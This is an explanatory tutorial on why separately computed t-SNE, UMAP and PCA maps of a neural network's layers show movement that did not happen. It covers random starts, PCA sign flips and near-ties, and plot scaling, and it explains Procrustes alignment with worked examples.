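# Comparing a neural network's representations from layer to layer with consistent projections

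## What does it mean to follow the same inputs through a network's layers?

An artificial neural network is a chain of functions called layers. The first layer takes a list of numbers as input, such as the pixels of an image. Each later layer computes a new list from the previous one, and the last list is the network's answer. The lists in between often hold hundreds or thousands of numbers and have no obvious meaning to a person. A common way to study them is to draw a map of a couple of thousand inputs for each layer. Each input is a point on a plane, and inputs for which the layer produces similar lists lie close together. The sequence of maps should show how the network reorganises its inputs with depth, for instance at which layer the images of 4s separate from the images of 9s.

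Two such maps can differ even where the layers hardly do, because the methods that draw the maps make arbitrary choices. A viewer who sees a group of points jump from left to right between layer 2 and layer 3 cannot tell from the pictures alone whether the network or the mapping method caused the jump.

### Activation vectors and correspondence

The running example is a small image classifier that Rauber, Fadel and colleagues (2017) trained in *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks* on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each image has 28 × 28 pixels, so the input is a list of 784 numbers. The input passes through four hidden layers (the layers between input and output) of 1000 neurons each, then an output layer of ten neurons, one per digit. The network correctly classifies 98.52% of test images, which were not used in training.

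A neuron in a hidden layer does very little. It takes the outputs of all neurons in the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and replaces a negative result by zero:

$$a_j^{(l)} = \max\Big(0,\; b_j^{(l)} + \sum_k w_{jk}^{(l)}\, a_k^{(l-1)}\Big)$$

Here $a_j^{(l)}$ is the output, or activation, of neuron $j$ in layer $l$. Training adjusts the weights $w$ and constants $b$ until the network makes few errors.

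A layer's **activation vector** is the list of outputs from all its neurons for one input. In the example it has 1000 entries, one per neuron, so it can be read as a point in a 1000-dimensional space. A picture of a 7 gives four such points, one in each hidden layer. Rauber and colleagues treat each point as an alternative, learned description of the picture, since it depends only on the layer below and on the weights.

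One point is not very informative by itself, so the comparison uses the **layer representation**, the set of activation vectors that one layer gives to a fixed set of inputs. Rauber and colleagues drew 2000 test images at random and used the same 2000 throughout, so each hidden layer yields a table with 2000 rows and 1000 columns. Row 731 is the same image in every table. This pairing is the **correspondence** between layers, and the experimenter knows it from having fed the images in. Without it, one could still compare the overall shape of two maps but could not say whether a particular image had moved.

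### Layers and epochs

In a network with fixed weights, an image's activation vector changes from one layer to the next because different neurons process the image. The vector at a given layer also changes slightly after each epoch of training, a full pass through the training data, because the weights have changed a little. Rauber and colleagues call these two kinds of change inter-layer and inter-epoch evolution.

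Their measurements include an example of each. They score a map by its neighbourhood hit, the average share of a projected point's nearest neighbours (they use six) that belong to its own class. For the last hidden layer of the MNIST classifier the score was 83.78% before any training and 98.36% after 100 epochs. That is a change across epochs, in one and the same set of neurons. For a change across layers they turned to a harder collection, the photographed house numbers of the SVHN dataset. In a trained network of the same design the first hidden layer scored 52.78% and the last 67%. (These are scores of two-dimensional maps, so they carry over whatever errors the maps contain.)

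Researchers have tested many consistent projection methods on training epochs, or on time steps of some other process, and a method that works there may not work on layers.

### What a projection keeps: PCA

A **projection** assigns each high-dimensional point a position in two or sometimes three dimensions, in a way meant to preserve chosen aspects of the data's structure. It cannot preserve all of them. For example, eleven points can all be the same distance from one another in ten dimensions, but only three can on a plane. Projection methods differ mainly in which aspects they sacrifice.

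Principal component analysis (PCA) is the oldest projection method in common use. It shifts the points so that their average lies at the origin, then finds the direction along which they vary most and, at right angles to it, the direction of greatest remaining variance. A point's two map coordinates are its positions along these directions, and PCA discards the other 998. The map is a view of the cloud from one side, so two points never appear farther apart than they really are, but they can appear much closer. For example, two classes that differ only along the third direction overlap on the map.

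Each PCA axis is a fixed weighted combination of neurons, and large distances in a PCA projection are fairly trustworthy. PCA is less reliable for close neighbours. Van der Maaten and Hinton (2008) point out in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* that linear methods like PCA focus on keeping dissimilar points apart, but when data lies on a curved surface in a high-dimensional space, it is usually more important to keep very similar points together.

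### t-SNE, step by step

Van der Maaten and Hinton's own method, t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding or t-SNE, gives up on large distances and tries to keep neighbourhoods. It starts by turning distances in the data into probabilities. For each point $x_i$, imagine picking a neighbour at random, with near points much likelier than far ones:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-\lVert x_i - x_k\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}$$

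Each point has its own width $\sigma_i$, which sets how far its neighbourhood extends. The user chooses the perplexity, which is roughly the effective number of neighbours per point and typically between 5 and 50, and the algorithm searches for the $\sigma_i$ that yields it. The width is smaller in dense regions than in sparse ones. The algorithm then averages the two directions and divides by the number of points $n$ to get one value per pair, $p_{ij} = (p_{j|i} + p_{i|j})/2n$. These values sum to 1.

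The second step does something similar for the positions $y_i$ on the plane:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1 + \lVert y_i - y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}(1 + \lVert y_k - y_l\rVert^2)^{-1}}$$

This formula uses a Student t-distribution (the "t" in the name) because its tail is much longer than that of the bell curve in the first step. In high dimensions, many points can lie at a moderate distance from a given point, and a plane has far too little room for them all. Trying to preserve their true distances would squash them into the middle. The long tail lets moderately distant points sit much farther apart on the map than in the data, which opens gaps between clusters.

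Now the two sets of probabilities can be compared. The cost of a map is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution stands in for another:

$$C = \sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

The t-SNE cost penalises separating true neighbours much more than placing unrelated points together. In a toy data set, if two true neighbours have $p_{ij} = 0.1$ but the map places them far apart, so that $q_{ij} = 0.001$, the pair adds 0.1 × ln 100, or about 0.46, to the cost. If the numbers are swapped, so that two unrelated points sit side by side on the map, the term is about −0.005. There is still a mild penalty, because the $q_{ij}$ must sum to 1 and giving too much probability to the wrong pair leaves less for the right ones.

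The last step is to find positions that make the cost small. The algorithm scatters the map points at random in a tiny cloud around the origin and then improves the layout by gradient descent, that is, by many small moves, each in the direction that lowers the cost fastest. The direction for point $i$ comes from

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial y_i} = 4\sum_j (p_{ij} - q_{ij})(y_i - y_j)(1 + \lVert y_i - y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}$$

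which behaves like a set of springs. Where $p_{ij}$ exceeds $q_{ij}$ the spring pulls the two points together, and where it falls short the spring pushes them apart. Van der Maaten and Hinton ran 1000 such moves. The cost has many valleys, and the descent settles in one that depends on where it began, which is one cause of false movement between separately computed maps.

### What the gaps in a t-SNE map mean

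A t-SNE map is good evidence about which points are near each other, but not about the distances between clusters. At five widths $\sigma_i$ from a point, the bell curve has fallen to about four millionths of its peak, and at fifty widths it is practically zero. In both cases $p_{ij}$ is close to zero, so t-SNE has almost no information for placing one cluster five times as far away as another. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025), a literature review, lists taking these distances at face value as a common error in published data analysis, for both t-SNE and other nonlinear methods.

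Even clusters that look well separated in a t-SNE map may not be well separated in the data. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that for any data set with well-separated clusters, there is another with arbitrarily weakly separated clusters that has exactly the same possible t-SNE maps. This is because adding the same constant $C$ to every squared distance shrinks each exponential in the formula for $p_{j|i}$ by the same factor, which cancels between the numerator and denominator. For example, if the squared distance is 1 within clusters and 9 between them, the clusters lie three times as far apart as their members do. Adding 100 to every squared distance makes the distances about 10.05 and 10.44, which are nearly equal, but leaves t-SNE's probabilities unchanged.

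Two layers could separate the classes to very different degrees and still produce the same picture, so someone comparing the layers could miss a real change. The better-known worry is the opposite error, where the picture shows movement between layers that doesn't reflect a real change.

### UMAP, by comparison

Uniform manifold approximation and projection, or UMAP, is the other method in wide use. McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, give a derivation from topology, but in practice it is easiest to describe by its differences from t-SNE. It too gives nearby pairs in the data a high similarity and then moves points on a plane to match. It does so only for each point's $k$ nearest neighbours, and it measures distance from the nearest neighbour outwards, so that the nearest neighbour always gets the full similarity of 1. It does not rescale the similarities to sum to 1 over all pairs.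 With $v_{ij}$ for similarity in the data and $w_{ij}$ for similarity on the map, its cost is

$$C = \sum_{i\neq j} v_{ij}\log\frac{v_{ij}}{w_{ij}} + (1 - v_{ij})\log\frac{1 - v_{ij}}{1 - w_{ij}}$$

The first term in UMAP's objective resembles t-SNE's and pulls neighbours together. The second explicitly penalizes placing unrelated points close together, and UMAP estimates it from a random sample of pairs, which saves a lot of time. UMAP also usually starts from a layout computed from the neighbour graph instead of a random one, but the sampling still makes results vary between runs.

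t-SNE and UMAP are closely related. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) describes earlier work which found that increasing the attraction between neighbours in t-SNE produces a spectrum of maps, including UMAP's. Weak attraction separates clusters more sharply and keeps more of the true nearest neighbours, while strong attraction shows more of the connections between clusters. McInnes and colleagues argue that UMAP captures more of the large-scale arrangement than t-SNE does, but they also say that UMAP's axes have no specific meaning and that a user who cares mainly about global structure may do better with another method.

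### Why layers are harder to compare than repeated measurements

A network's layers don't share a fixed set of quantities and units, so we can't learn how an input's representation changes by subtracting one layer's values from another's. By contrast, a weather station that records temperature, pressure and humidity every hour always puts pressure in the second column, in the same unit, so we can subtract Monday's record from Tuesday's to see how the weather changed.

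First, the layers differ in width. In the running example, the input has 784 values, each hidden layer has 1000 neurons, and the output has 10. Rauber and colleagues also trained a convolutional network, a type designed for images, on the same digits, and its last three layers have 3136, 512 and 10 neurons. A vector with 3136 entries can't be subtracted from or averaged with one that has 512.

Having the same width doesn't make two layers directly comparable. The second and third hidden layers of the example both have 1000 neurons, but neuron 5 in one doesn't correspond to neuron 5 in the other, because the numbering is arbitrary. If we swap neurons 5 and 812 in the second hidden layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network computes exactly the same function as before, but subtracting one layer's vector from the next would give a different result.

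Layers also differ in scale. A hidden neuron in this network has no upper limit on its output, but the ten numbers in the final layer lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1, so two output vectors can be at most about 1.41 apart. The effect on a map depends on the method. t-SNE fits its widths $\sigma_i$ to the data, so doubling every distance leaves its map unchanged, whereas PCA draws a layer with larger activations as a larger cloud.

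We can compare how the inputs relate to each other at different layers. Each layer, whatever its width, gives a 2000 × 2000 table of distances between the same images, so we can compare the tables entry by entry. If images 12 and 731 are close together at layer 2 and far apart at layer 4, that change does not depend on how the neurons are numbered.

Neurons are easier to match across epochs than across layers. The layer keeps its width, and neuron 5 at epoch 41 is the same neuron as at epoch 40, with slightly different weights.

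### The residual stream

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, remove the first of these obstacles. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector for each. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe how the layers act on it. No layer replaces the vector. Each reads it, computes something, and adds the result back, so that after $l$ layers

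$$x^{(l)} = x^{(0)} + f_1(x^{(0)}) + f_2(x^{(1)}) + \dots + f_l(x^{(l-1)})$$

where $x^{(0)}$ is the token's initial vector. This running sum is the **residual stream**. Since one can only add vectors of equal length, it has the same width at every depth, from hundreds of dimensions in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Subtraction now makes sense: the vector after layer 8 minus the vector after layer 7 is precisely what layer 8 wrote. The "same input" to follow is one token in one particular text, say the last token of each of 2000 sentences.

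Directions in the stream may not mean the same thing at every layer. Elhage and colleagues note that, in theory, the individual coordinates have no particular meaning, since one could rotate the whole stream, and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. (In practice some coordinates do stand out. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* tentatively attributes this to Adam, the usual rule for updating weights during training.) But this is a single rotation applied to all layers at once, so it doesn't show whether a direction that carries some information at layer 5 still carries it at layer 20.

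The direction that represents a concept often changes from layer to layer. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) took pairs of sentences that do or do not express some concept, such as formality or credibility, and at each layer computed the direction from the average vector of one group to the average vector of the other. Henry then compared the directions at the start and end of each stretch of layers around a point where the two groups separate best. Over 29 models and 17 concepts, the mean cosine between the two directions was 0.285, an angle of about 73 degrees, where 1 would mean no turning and 0 a right angle. Estimation noise alone would have left the cosine near 0.970. The direction turned less over a single step, with a mean cosine of 0.828 between the last layer of a stretch and the layer just after it. This is one researcher's result for one way of defining a direction,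 with each layer's direction estimated separately, but noise is unlikely to explain the gap between 0.285 and 0.970.

A concept's direction can change from layer to layer even though layers only add to the stream, and information stays there until a later layer cancels it. Suppose a concept starts as a difference of length 1 along one direction, and later layers write a difference of length 3.4 at right angles to it. The original difference is still there, but the combined direction now has a cosine of about 0.28 with the old one. Tools for reading transformers have had to allow for this change. The tuned lens, which estimates from a middle layer what the model would predict next, fits a separate translation for every layer because, according to *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026), the stream's frame of reference moves with depth.

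Comparisons across epochs can also be unreliable. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports a test on Pythia-70m, a small open language model, at training steps 3,000 and 143,000. A description of one layer's activations explained 0.907 of their variance at the checkpoint on which it was fitted. Applied unchanged to the other checkpoint, it scored −0.86, which is worse than guessing the average every time. Rotating it raised the score to 0.73. Over a shorter stretch of training in a toy model, the unrotated description still explained between 0.90 and 0.95 of the variance. Comparing epochs therefore has an advantage over comparing layers when the checkpoints are close together, but that advantage shrinks as they move apart.

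### The goal

Rauber and colleagues state the task generally in the 2017 paper. They consider a sequence of layer representations $A[1], \dots, A[T]$ in which each vector of $A[t]$ corresponds to a vector of $A[t+1]$ that comes from the same input. When making one projection of each representation, they write, it is essential to "eliminate variability between projections that does not reflect changes in the ...". Such variability can be called **artefactual variability**. In *Visualizing Time-Dependent Data Using Dynamic t-SNE*, Rauber, Falcão and Telea (2016) had called the same fault temporal incoherence for data that change over time.

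The phrase "changes in the high-dimensional data" needs careful interpretation. If a layer only rotates all 2000 vectors rigidly, every activation changes but the distances between images stay the same. A t-SNE map should not move in this case because, as the 2016 paper observes, t-SNE's cost depends only on distances and its maps convey only relative position. For such methods, a real change is a change in how the inputs lie relative to one another. Printing the map of layer 1 four times would trivially satisfy the sentence by removing all the false movement, but it would also hide all the real movement.

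## Why do separately computed projections show changes that did not happen?

The simplest way to map a network's layers is **per-layer projection**, which runs t-SNE or PCA separately on each layer's activation vectors and puts the maps side by side. Researchers still use this method. *Spatial Induction Heads* (2026), a study of small transformers, runs t-SNE independently on each stage of the residual stream. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) fits a separate PCA to layers 0, 12, 18 and 33 of a language model. Both use the maps as illustrations and make their measurements without them, which is sensible because two such maps can differ for at least five reasons unrelated to the layers.

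### Random starts

When t-SNE starts from a random layout, it can settle in any of several local minima of its loss function. Some of these minima give the same map rotated or reflected, because neither change affects the loss. Others give different arrangements. In a map of handwritten digits, for example, the 3s may lie beside the 8s in one run and beside the 5s in the next, and no rotation or reflection turns one map into the other.

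The size of the effect depends on the data. *The Shape of Attraction in UMAP* (2025) reports 100 UMAP runs from random starts on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. It compares the maps by Procrustes distance, the mismatch left after shifting, rotating, reflecting and rescaling one map to fit another as well as possible. A distance of zero means the fitted maps are identical. The average distance was 0.72 for Fashion-MNIST, 0.27 for a set of newsgroup posts and 0.91 for one set of single-cell gene-activity measurements.

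Changing a projection's random starting point affects where points land more than which points are neighbours. *A Large-Scale Sensitivity Analysis on Latent Embeddings and Dimensionality Reductions* (2024) compared maps of text collections that differed only in the random seed, and found that t-SNE kept the same points together far more consistently than the other methods. But the groups can still land anywhere on the map. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Time-Dependent Multidimensional Projection Techniques*, Vernier, Garcia and colleagues (2020) show two successive t-SNE maps of clothing pictures with the same local structure but drastically different cluster positions.

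Current software removes some of this randomness. According to scikit-learn's *TSNE* documentation, the default start has been a PCA map since version 1.2, which is usually more stable than a random start. This start still inherits any flip or swap in that layer's PCA, which can happen for reasons described below. Fixing the random seed also helps. umap-learn's *UMAP Reproducibility* guide shows two runs with the same seed agreeing in every coordinate, but a seed only guarantees the same map for the same data, and the data differs between layers.

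### Ten clusters that only tighten

In the 2016 paper, Rauber and colleagues tested the effect of a fixed start on artificial data whose changes they knew exactly. They drew 200 points from each of ten Gaussian (bell-shaped) clouds in 100 dimensions. They then moved every point 10% of the remaining distance towards the centre of its cloud, and repeated this until they had a sequence of ten data sets. The centres never move, and each is the same distance, √2, from every other. An accurate sequence of maps would therefore show ten clusters shrinking in place.

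Separate t-SNE runs on the ten data sets all started from the same random positions, but the clusters still changed places from map to map, even in the late steps, where they were well separated. A variant of t-SNE that penalises movement kept each cluster in roughly the same place, so the data did not require the rearrangement.

The clusters change position from map to map because ten equidistant centres do not fit on a plane. Every map has to put some clusters next to each other and others far apart, and the choice of which is arbitrary. At the first step the clusters are barely distinct. Two points from the same cloud are typically √20 ≈ 4.47 apart, and two points from different clouds √22 ≈ 4.69. By the tenth step those distances are about 1.73 and 2.24. This growth in separation is real, and a map should show it. But slight differences in the distances can also lead the optimisation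 to a different arrangement, even from the same starting positions.

Bergam and colleagues prove an extreme form of this sensitivity. For any two maps that t-SNE could produce of the same number of points, there are two data sets whose squared distances differ by an arbitrarily small percentage, and each map is a stationary point of t-SNE's gradient descent for one of them. In their demonstration, changing the squared distances among 200 almost equidistant points by at most 1% gives strikingly different maps. They also drew points from two high-dimensional clusters and found that adding a single point at the overall mean destroyed the two clusters on the map.

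These are constructed worst cases, and projections of a trained network's last hidden layer, where the classes are compact, are probably more stable. But near-equal distances are common in high-dimensional data, and the instability does occur in real networks. In *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour*, Li, Zhao and Scheidegger (2020) mapped the ten outputs of a small digit classifier after each epoch of training. The network starts to stabilise at epoch 30, yet its t-SNE and UMAP maps differ considerably between epochs 30, 31 and 32, and keep differing up to epoch 99. The activations hardly change between these successive epochs. They usually change more between successive layers, which makes it harder to tell false movement from real movement.

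### A hundred identical copies

Starting each map from the finished map before it, to avoid the jumps, can also go wrong. Rauber and colleagues show this with an extreme case, a sequence in which nothing changes. They took a convolutional network after one epoch of training and recorded its last hidden layer's 512-dimensional activation vector for each of 2000 MNIST test images. They copied this data set 100 times and gave the copies to t-SNE in order. Each run lasted 1000 iterations and passed its result on as the starting layout of the next.

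The layout changes substantially between copy 1 and copy 50, and it is still changing, more slowly, at copy 100. This happens because 1000 moves are too few for the optimiser to reach a local minimum. Each copy continues from where the previous one stopped, so the layout has had 50,000 moves by copy 50 and 100,000 by copy 100. A viewer who took the copies for layers would mistake the optimiser's progress for changes made by the network.

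Running every map for 100,000 iterations would be impractical, and Rauber and colleagues report that tuning the settings for faster convergence is not trivial. They consider starting each map from the previous one workable in some cases. However, later maps then always start from a more optimized state than earlier ones, so the bias increases with network depth and can be mistaken for the trend the analyst is looking for.

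Maps with independent starts can also converge unequally, though without the steady drift. scikit-learn's version stops after 1000 steps, or earlier if the forces on the points become tiny or 300 steps pass without progress. One layer's map may therefore have converged when it stops, while another's has not.

### Signs and near-ties in PCA

For a given set of points, PCA finds the directions of greatest variance exactly, with no random start and no local minima. Separate PCA maps can still disagree, because those directions are not always well defined.

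Principal component analysis does not determine the sign of each axis. If the points vary most along some direction $v$, they vary just as much along $-v$, and the software must pick one. The tutorial *Principal Component Analysis* (2018) shows four equally correct maps of the same flower measurements, one for each combination of axis directions. When the software picks different signs for two layers, the second map appears as a mirror image of the first if one axis is flipped, or rotated by 180 degrees if both are.

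Near-ties cause larger problems. For example, four inputs, A to D, might vary along only two directions of the activation space, $e_1$ and $e_2$, and each might move by 0.01 between two layers.

| Input | Layer 1, along ($e_1$, $e_2$) | Layer 2, along ($e_1$, $e_2$) | PCA map of layer 1 | PCA map of layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.01, 0) | (1.00, 0) | (1.01, 0) | (0, 1.00) |
| B | (0, 1.00) | (0, 1.01) | (0, 1.00) | (−1.01, 0) |
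| C | (−1.01, 0) | (−1.00, 0) | (−1.01, 0) | (0, −1.00) |
| D | (0, −1.00) | (0, −1.01) | (0, −1.00) | (1.01, 0) |

At layer 1 the variance is 0.510 along $e_1$ and 0.500 along $e_2$, so PCA makes $e_1$ the horizontal axis. At layer 2 the two variances are swapped, so $e_2$ becomes the horizontal axis. If the software also happens to return $-e_2$ instead of $e_2$, A moves from the right of the map to the top and B from the top to the left, so the whole picture turns by 90 degrees. Each point moves about 1.42 on the map, although its real movement is only 0.01. With the other sign, the swap would have mirrored the picture across its diagonal.

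In real data the variation along $e_1$ and $e_2$ is seldom perfectly uncorrelated, and then the axes turn quickly where they would otherwise jump. If the variances are $s_1$ and $s_2$ and the covariance is $c$, the first PCA axis makes an angle $\theta$ with $e_1$ given by

$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2c}{s_1 - s_2}$$

With $c = 0.001$, changing $s_1 - s_2$ from 0.01 to −0.01 turns the axis from about 6 to 84 degrees. In *A Scale Invariance Property of PCA*, Landy (2026) found the same behaviour when the unit of one measurement gradually changes, with the axes rotating rapidly and exchanging orientations as their two variances approach each other.

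In *The curse of isotropy*, Szwagier and Pennec (2023) worked out when two neighbouring variances are too close to treat as different. They compared a statistical model in which the two are equal with one in which they differ, penalising the second for its extra parameters. They conclude that with 1000 samples, two variances should be treated as equal if the gap is below 21% of the larger one. Their formula gives about 16% for 2000 samples, the number of images in the MNIST example. These limits are rules of thumb, because the formula assumes Gaussian data and other criteria they tried give roughly 10 to 20% for 1000 samples.

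Gaps of this size occur in networks. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists the share of variance along each of the first two PCA axes for every layer of the language model Pythia-160M. For the embedding, the initial vector of each token, the shares are 5.02% and 4.42%, so the second is 12% smaller than the first. The 65,705 activations used in that measurement are probably enough to tell the axes apart, but a map of 2000 tokens would fall below the limit. At layer 3 the shares are 92.70% and 0.81%, too far apart for the axes to swap.

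A tie in variance between the first two axes only rotates or mirrors the map, since both directions remain on it. If the second and third variances are close, those axes can swap, which replaces one of the map's directions with a new one. *Claim-Specific Admissibility of PCA Biplot Interpretations* (2026) points out that in an exact tie, the data determine the plane that the second and third axes span but not the axes within it. The map's vertical axis is then an arbitrary direction in that plane, and rotating the finished map cannot restore the earlier view.

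*Guided Stable Dynamic Projections* (Vernier, Comba and Telea, 2021) compares projections of the ten tightening clusters by drawing a line through each point's positions over the ten steps. With one PCA for all steps, the lines show the collapse fairly faithfully. Refitting the PCA at each step makes the points spiral, and running t-SNE at each step makes them move a lot, apparently at random.

The spirals probably come from near-ties in variance. Because the ten centres are equidistant, nine directions tie for the greatest variance, apart from chance differences in the sample. In the first step, the variance is about 0.2 in each of these directions and 0.1 in every other. Which two directions PCA draws therefore depends on the chance differences. As the clusters tighten, these differences shift, and the axes turn a little while the points move inwards. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for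 Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026), which describes software for examining language models, rejects separate PCAs because of the same risk: apparent movement between two layers could come partly from re-oriented axes.

### The scale of each plot

Plotting software normally sets each plot's limits to fit its points. Suppose 2000 points span −10 to 10 on the horizontal axis at one layer, and at the next layer one of them moves to 40. The horizontal range grows from 20 to 50, so the other 1999 points now fill only the left two fifths of the plot, although their coordinates have not changed.

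Rauber and colleagues used the same scale for all their maps of the tightening clusters, and they call the plot scale itself a significant source of variability. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) describes a tool that can keep the axis limits fixed between plots. For PCA, variation in plot scale is the easiest of the causes to remove. For t-SNE, fixed limits stop the plotting software from introducing changes in size, but the size of the map is still a poor measure of how spread out the activations are.

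### Which changes should a map show?

In the examples so far, we could tell which movement was false because the data did not change or its history was known. For real layers, we need a rule to judge this. Li, Zhao and Scheidegger propose **data-visual correspondence**, the principle that the size of a change in the picture should match the size of the change in the data. A striking visual change, for example, should come from a large change in the data.

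Li and colleagues' digit classifier learns eight of the ten digits early in training, but does not recognise the 1s until epoch 14 or the 7s until epoch 21. The significant change between epochs 13 and 14 is therefore in the 1s, yet every point moves dramatically in the t-SNE and UMAP maps. In the UMAP map, the cluster of 1s turns into a new tentacle, but a viewer who did not know to look for this would probably miss it. Every point moves partly because its position depends on all the others. In t-SNE, for instance, the similarities $q_{ij}$ must sum to 1 over all pairs, so moving the 1s also changes the forces on the 4s. Li and colleagues found the change in the 1s easy to see in a linear projection that they held fixed across epochs.

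The principle goes back to Kindlmann and Scheidegger (2014), in *An Algebraic Process for Visualization Design*, who write it as an equation:

$$v(r_2(\alpha(x))) = \omega(v(r_1(x)))$$

Here $x$ is the data, $\alpha$ is a change to it, $r_1$ and $r_2$ are two ways of storing data in a computer, $v$ draws the picture, and $\omega$ is the change that a viewer sees. If $\alpha$ leaves the data unchanged, $\omega$ should leave the picture unchanged. When the picture changes only because the storage did, this is called a hallucinator. The sign of a PCA axis and the numbering of neurons in a layer are examples of such arbitrary storage choices.

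The equation does not determine which changes $\alpha$ matter. Li and colleagues give the example of a layer of two neurons followed by a layer that only reverses the sign of both. On fixed axes, every point crosses the origin and lands on the opposite side. This looks dramatic, but the layer has only rotated the data by 180 degrees, and all distances between inputs stay the same. They treat rotation as an artefact of representation and show only scaling and the non-linear steps, arguing that rotations matter much less in a network. They add that designers should state such choices openly.

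Other researchers need to keep the rotation. *Representations in Motion* (2026) examines how activations rotate from layer to layer in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for tasks such as lying on instruction. The rotation is its finding, so it computes the rotation in the full activation space and prints PCA maps only as illustrations. Measures of stability also depend on whether rotation should count. Vernier, Garcia and colleagues compare each point's movement on the map with the distance its data vector moved, so a method that ignored a rigid rotation would score badly on their measure. For Rauber and colleagues, the same method would be right because a t-SNE map conveys only relative position.

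Whether a rotation between layers is meaningful can depend on the architecture. In an ordinary classifier, it has no clear meaning because the neurons in the two layers do not correspond, but in a residual stream, rotating a direction may affect which later layers can use it.

Changes of scale and of the mean raise the same question. A layer might double every vector, or add one constant vector to all of them. Each common method already has an answer built in, whether or not the analyst wanted it:

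| Change between two layers | t-SNE, run per layer | PCA, centred and refitted per layer, one plot scale | Fixed axes, no centring, one plot scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| All vectors rotate rigidly | No change, apart from unstable runs | No change, apart from signs and near-ties | Points move, sometimes drastically |
| All vectors double in length | No change, apart from unstable runs | Cloud doubles in size | Cloud doubles in size |
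| The same vector is added to all | No change, apart from unstable runs | No change | Whole cloud shifts, if the vector has a part along the axes |

The tool for visualising language models mentioned above omits PCA's usual centring to keep the origin in its true position. It can also rescale all vectors to length 1 first, which emphasises their directions. As a check at layer 12, *Falsehood and Impossibility* repeats the PCA on vectors rescaled this way and tests how closely the first axis follows the length of the vectors. An analyst who cares only about which inputs lie near each other can ignore a common shift, but someone studying what a transformer layer writes into the residual stream may not want to, since adding the same vector to every token is something the network actually does.

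### Real changes that the picture hides

A map can also stay the same while the representations change from one layer to the next. Kindlmann and Scheidegger call such invisible changes confusers. Vernier, Garcia and colleagues treat them as the counterpart of false movement, because when a vector changes a lot but its point on the map hardly moves, the viewer wrongly concludes that nothing happened.

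A two-dimensional PCA map does not show changes perpendicular to its axes. In the Pythia-160M embedding, the two axes carry 9.4% of the variance, so a rearrangement in the other 90% might not appear on the map. At layer 3 they carry 93.5%, but almost all of it lies along one axis. Drawn to scale, the cloud of points is about eleven times as wide as it is high, and differences between inputs in any other direction nearly disappear. Automatic plot limits can hide real changes as well as produce false ones. If a layer doubles every distance, a PCA map with fitted limits looks the same as before.

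A t-SNE map can fail to show how strongly data are clustered. Bergam and colleagues demonstrate this with measurements of 2638 blood cells. They built a second data set in which every cell keeps its nearest neighbours in the same order but the clusters are barely separated, and its t-SNE map is essentially indistinguishable from the original's.

They also prove that t-SNE cannot draw one point very far from all the others, whatever the data. In their experiments, t-SNE often placed distant outliers inside ordinary clusters. If a layer moves a few inputs far from the rest, the t-SNE map could therefore fail to show it. A list of each input's distance to its nearest neighbour in the full activation space would reveal any isolated input.

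## How far do a shared start and later alignment go?

An analyst can remove some of the false movement between layers without changing the projection method, either by projecting each layer and then rotating the finished maps to match as closely as possible, or by controlling where each layer's t-SNE run starts. Both take little computation. Rauber and colleagues considered several versions before they mapped the four hidden layers of their MNIST classifier.

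### Turning finished maps until they agree

**Procrustes alignment** finds the rotation or reflection that brings one map as close as possible to another. Let $X$ and $Y$ be two maps of the same $n$ inputs, each written as a table with $n$ rows and two columns, where row 731 is the same image in both. We first shift both maps so that their averages lie at the origin, and then look for the 2 × 2 matrix $R$ that solves

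$$\min_{R^\top R = I}\; \lVert XR - Y\rVert^2$$

The condition $R^\top R = I$ allows only rotations and reflections. The quantity to minimise is the squared mismatch, the sum over all inputs of the squared distance between an input's two positions. Multiplying it out gives

$$\lVert XR - Y\rVert^2 = \lVert X\rVert^2 + \lVert Y\rVert^2 - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(R^\top X^\top Y)$$

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Turning a map changes no lengths, so only the last term depends on $R$, and the best $R$ makes the trace as large as possible. To find it, we use the singular value decomposition $X^\top Y = U\Sigma V^\top$, a standard factorisation in which $U$ and $V$ are rotations or reflections and $\Sigma$ has two non-negative numbers $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ on its diagonal. The trace becomes $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma V^\top R^\top U)$. Since $V^\top R^\top U$ is also a rotation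 or reflection, none of its entries exceeds 1, and the trace is at most $\sigma_1 + \sigma_2$. It reaches that value when $V^\top R^\top U$ is the identity, which means

$$R = UV^\top$$

The remaining mismatch is $\lVert X\rVert^2 + \lVert Y\rVert^2 - 2(\sigma_1 + \sigma_2)$. The calculation takes a fraction of a second and involves no random choices.

Later alignment is often enough for PCA maps. In the earlier example with inputs A to D, Procrustes alignment rotates the second map back by 90 degrees and reduces each point's apparent movement from about 1.42 to its true value of 0.01.

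### Four clusters on a square

Alignment cannot undo a rearrangement of clusters. Suppose one map places four clusters, each treated as a single point, at the corners (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1) of a square. A second map has the same four corners but may assign the clusters to them differently.

| Second map | Squared mismatch before alignment | After the best rotation or reflection |
|---|---|---|
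| The whole square turns by 90 degrees | 16 | 0 |
| Two opposite clusters swap places | 16 | 0 |
| Two adjacent clusters swap places | 8 | 8 |

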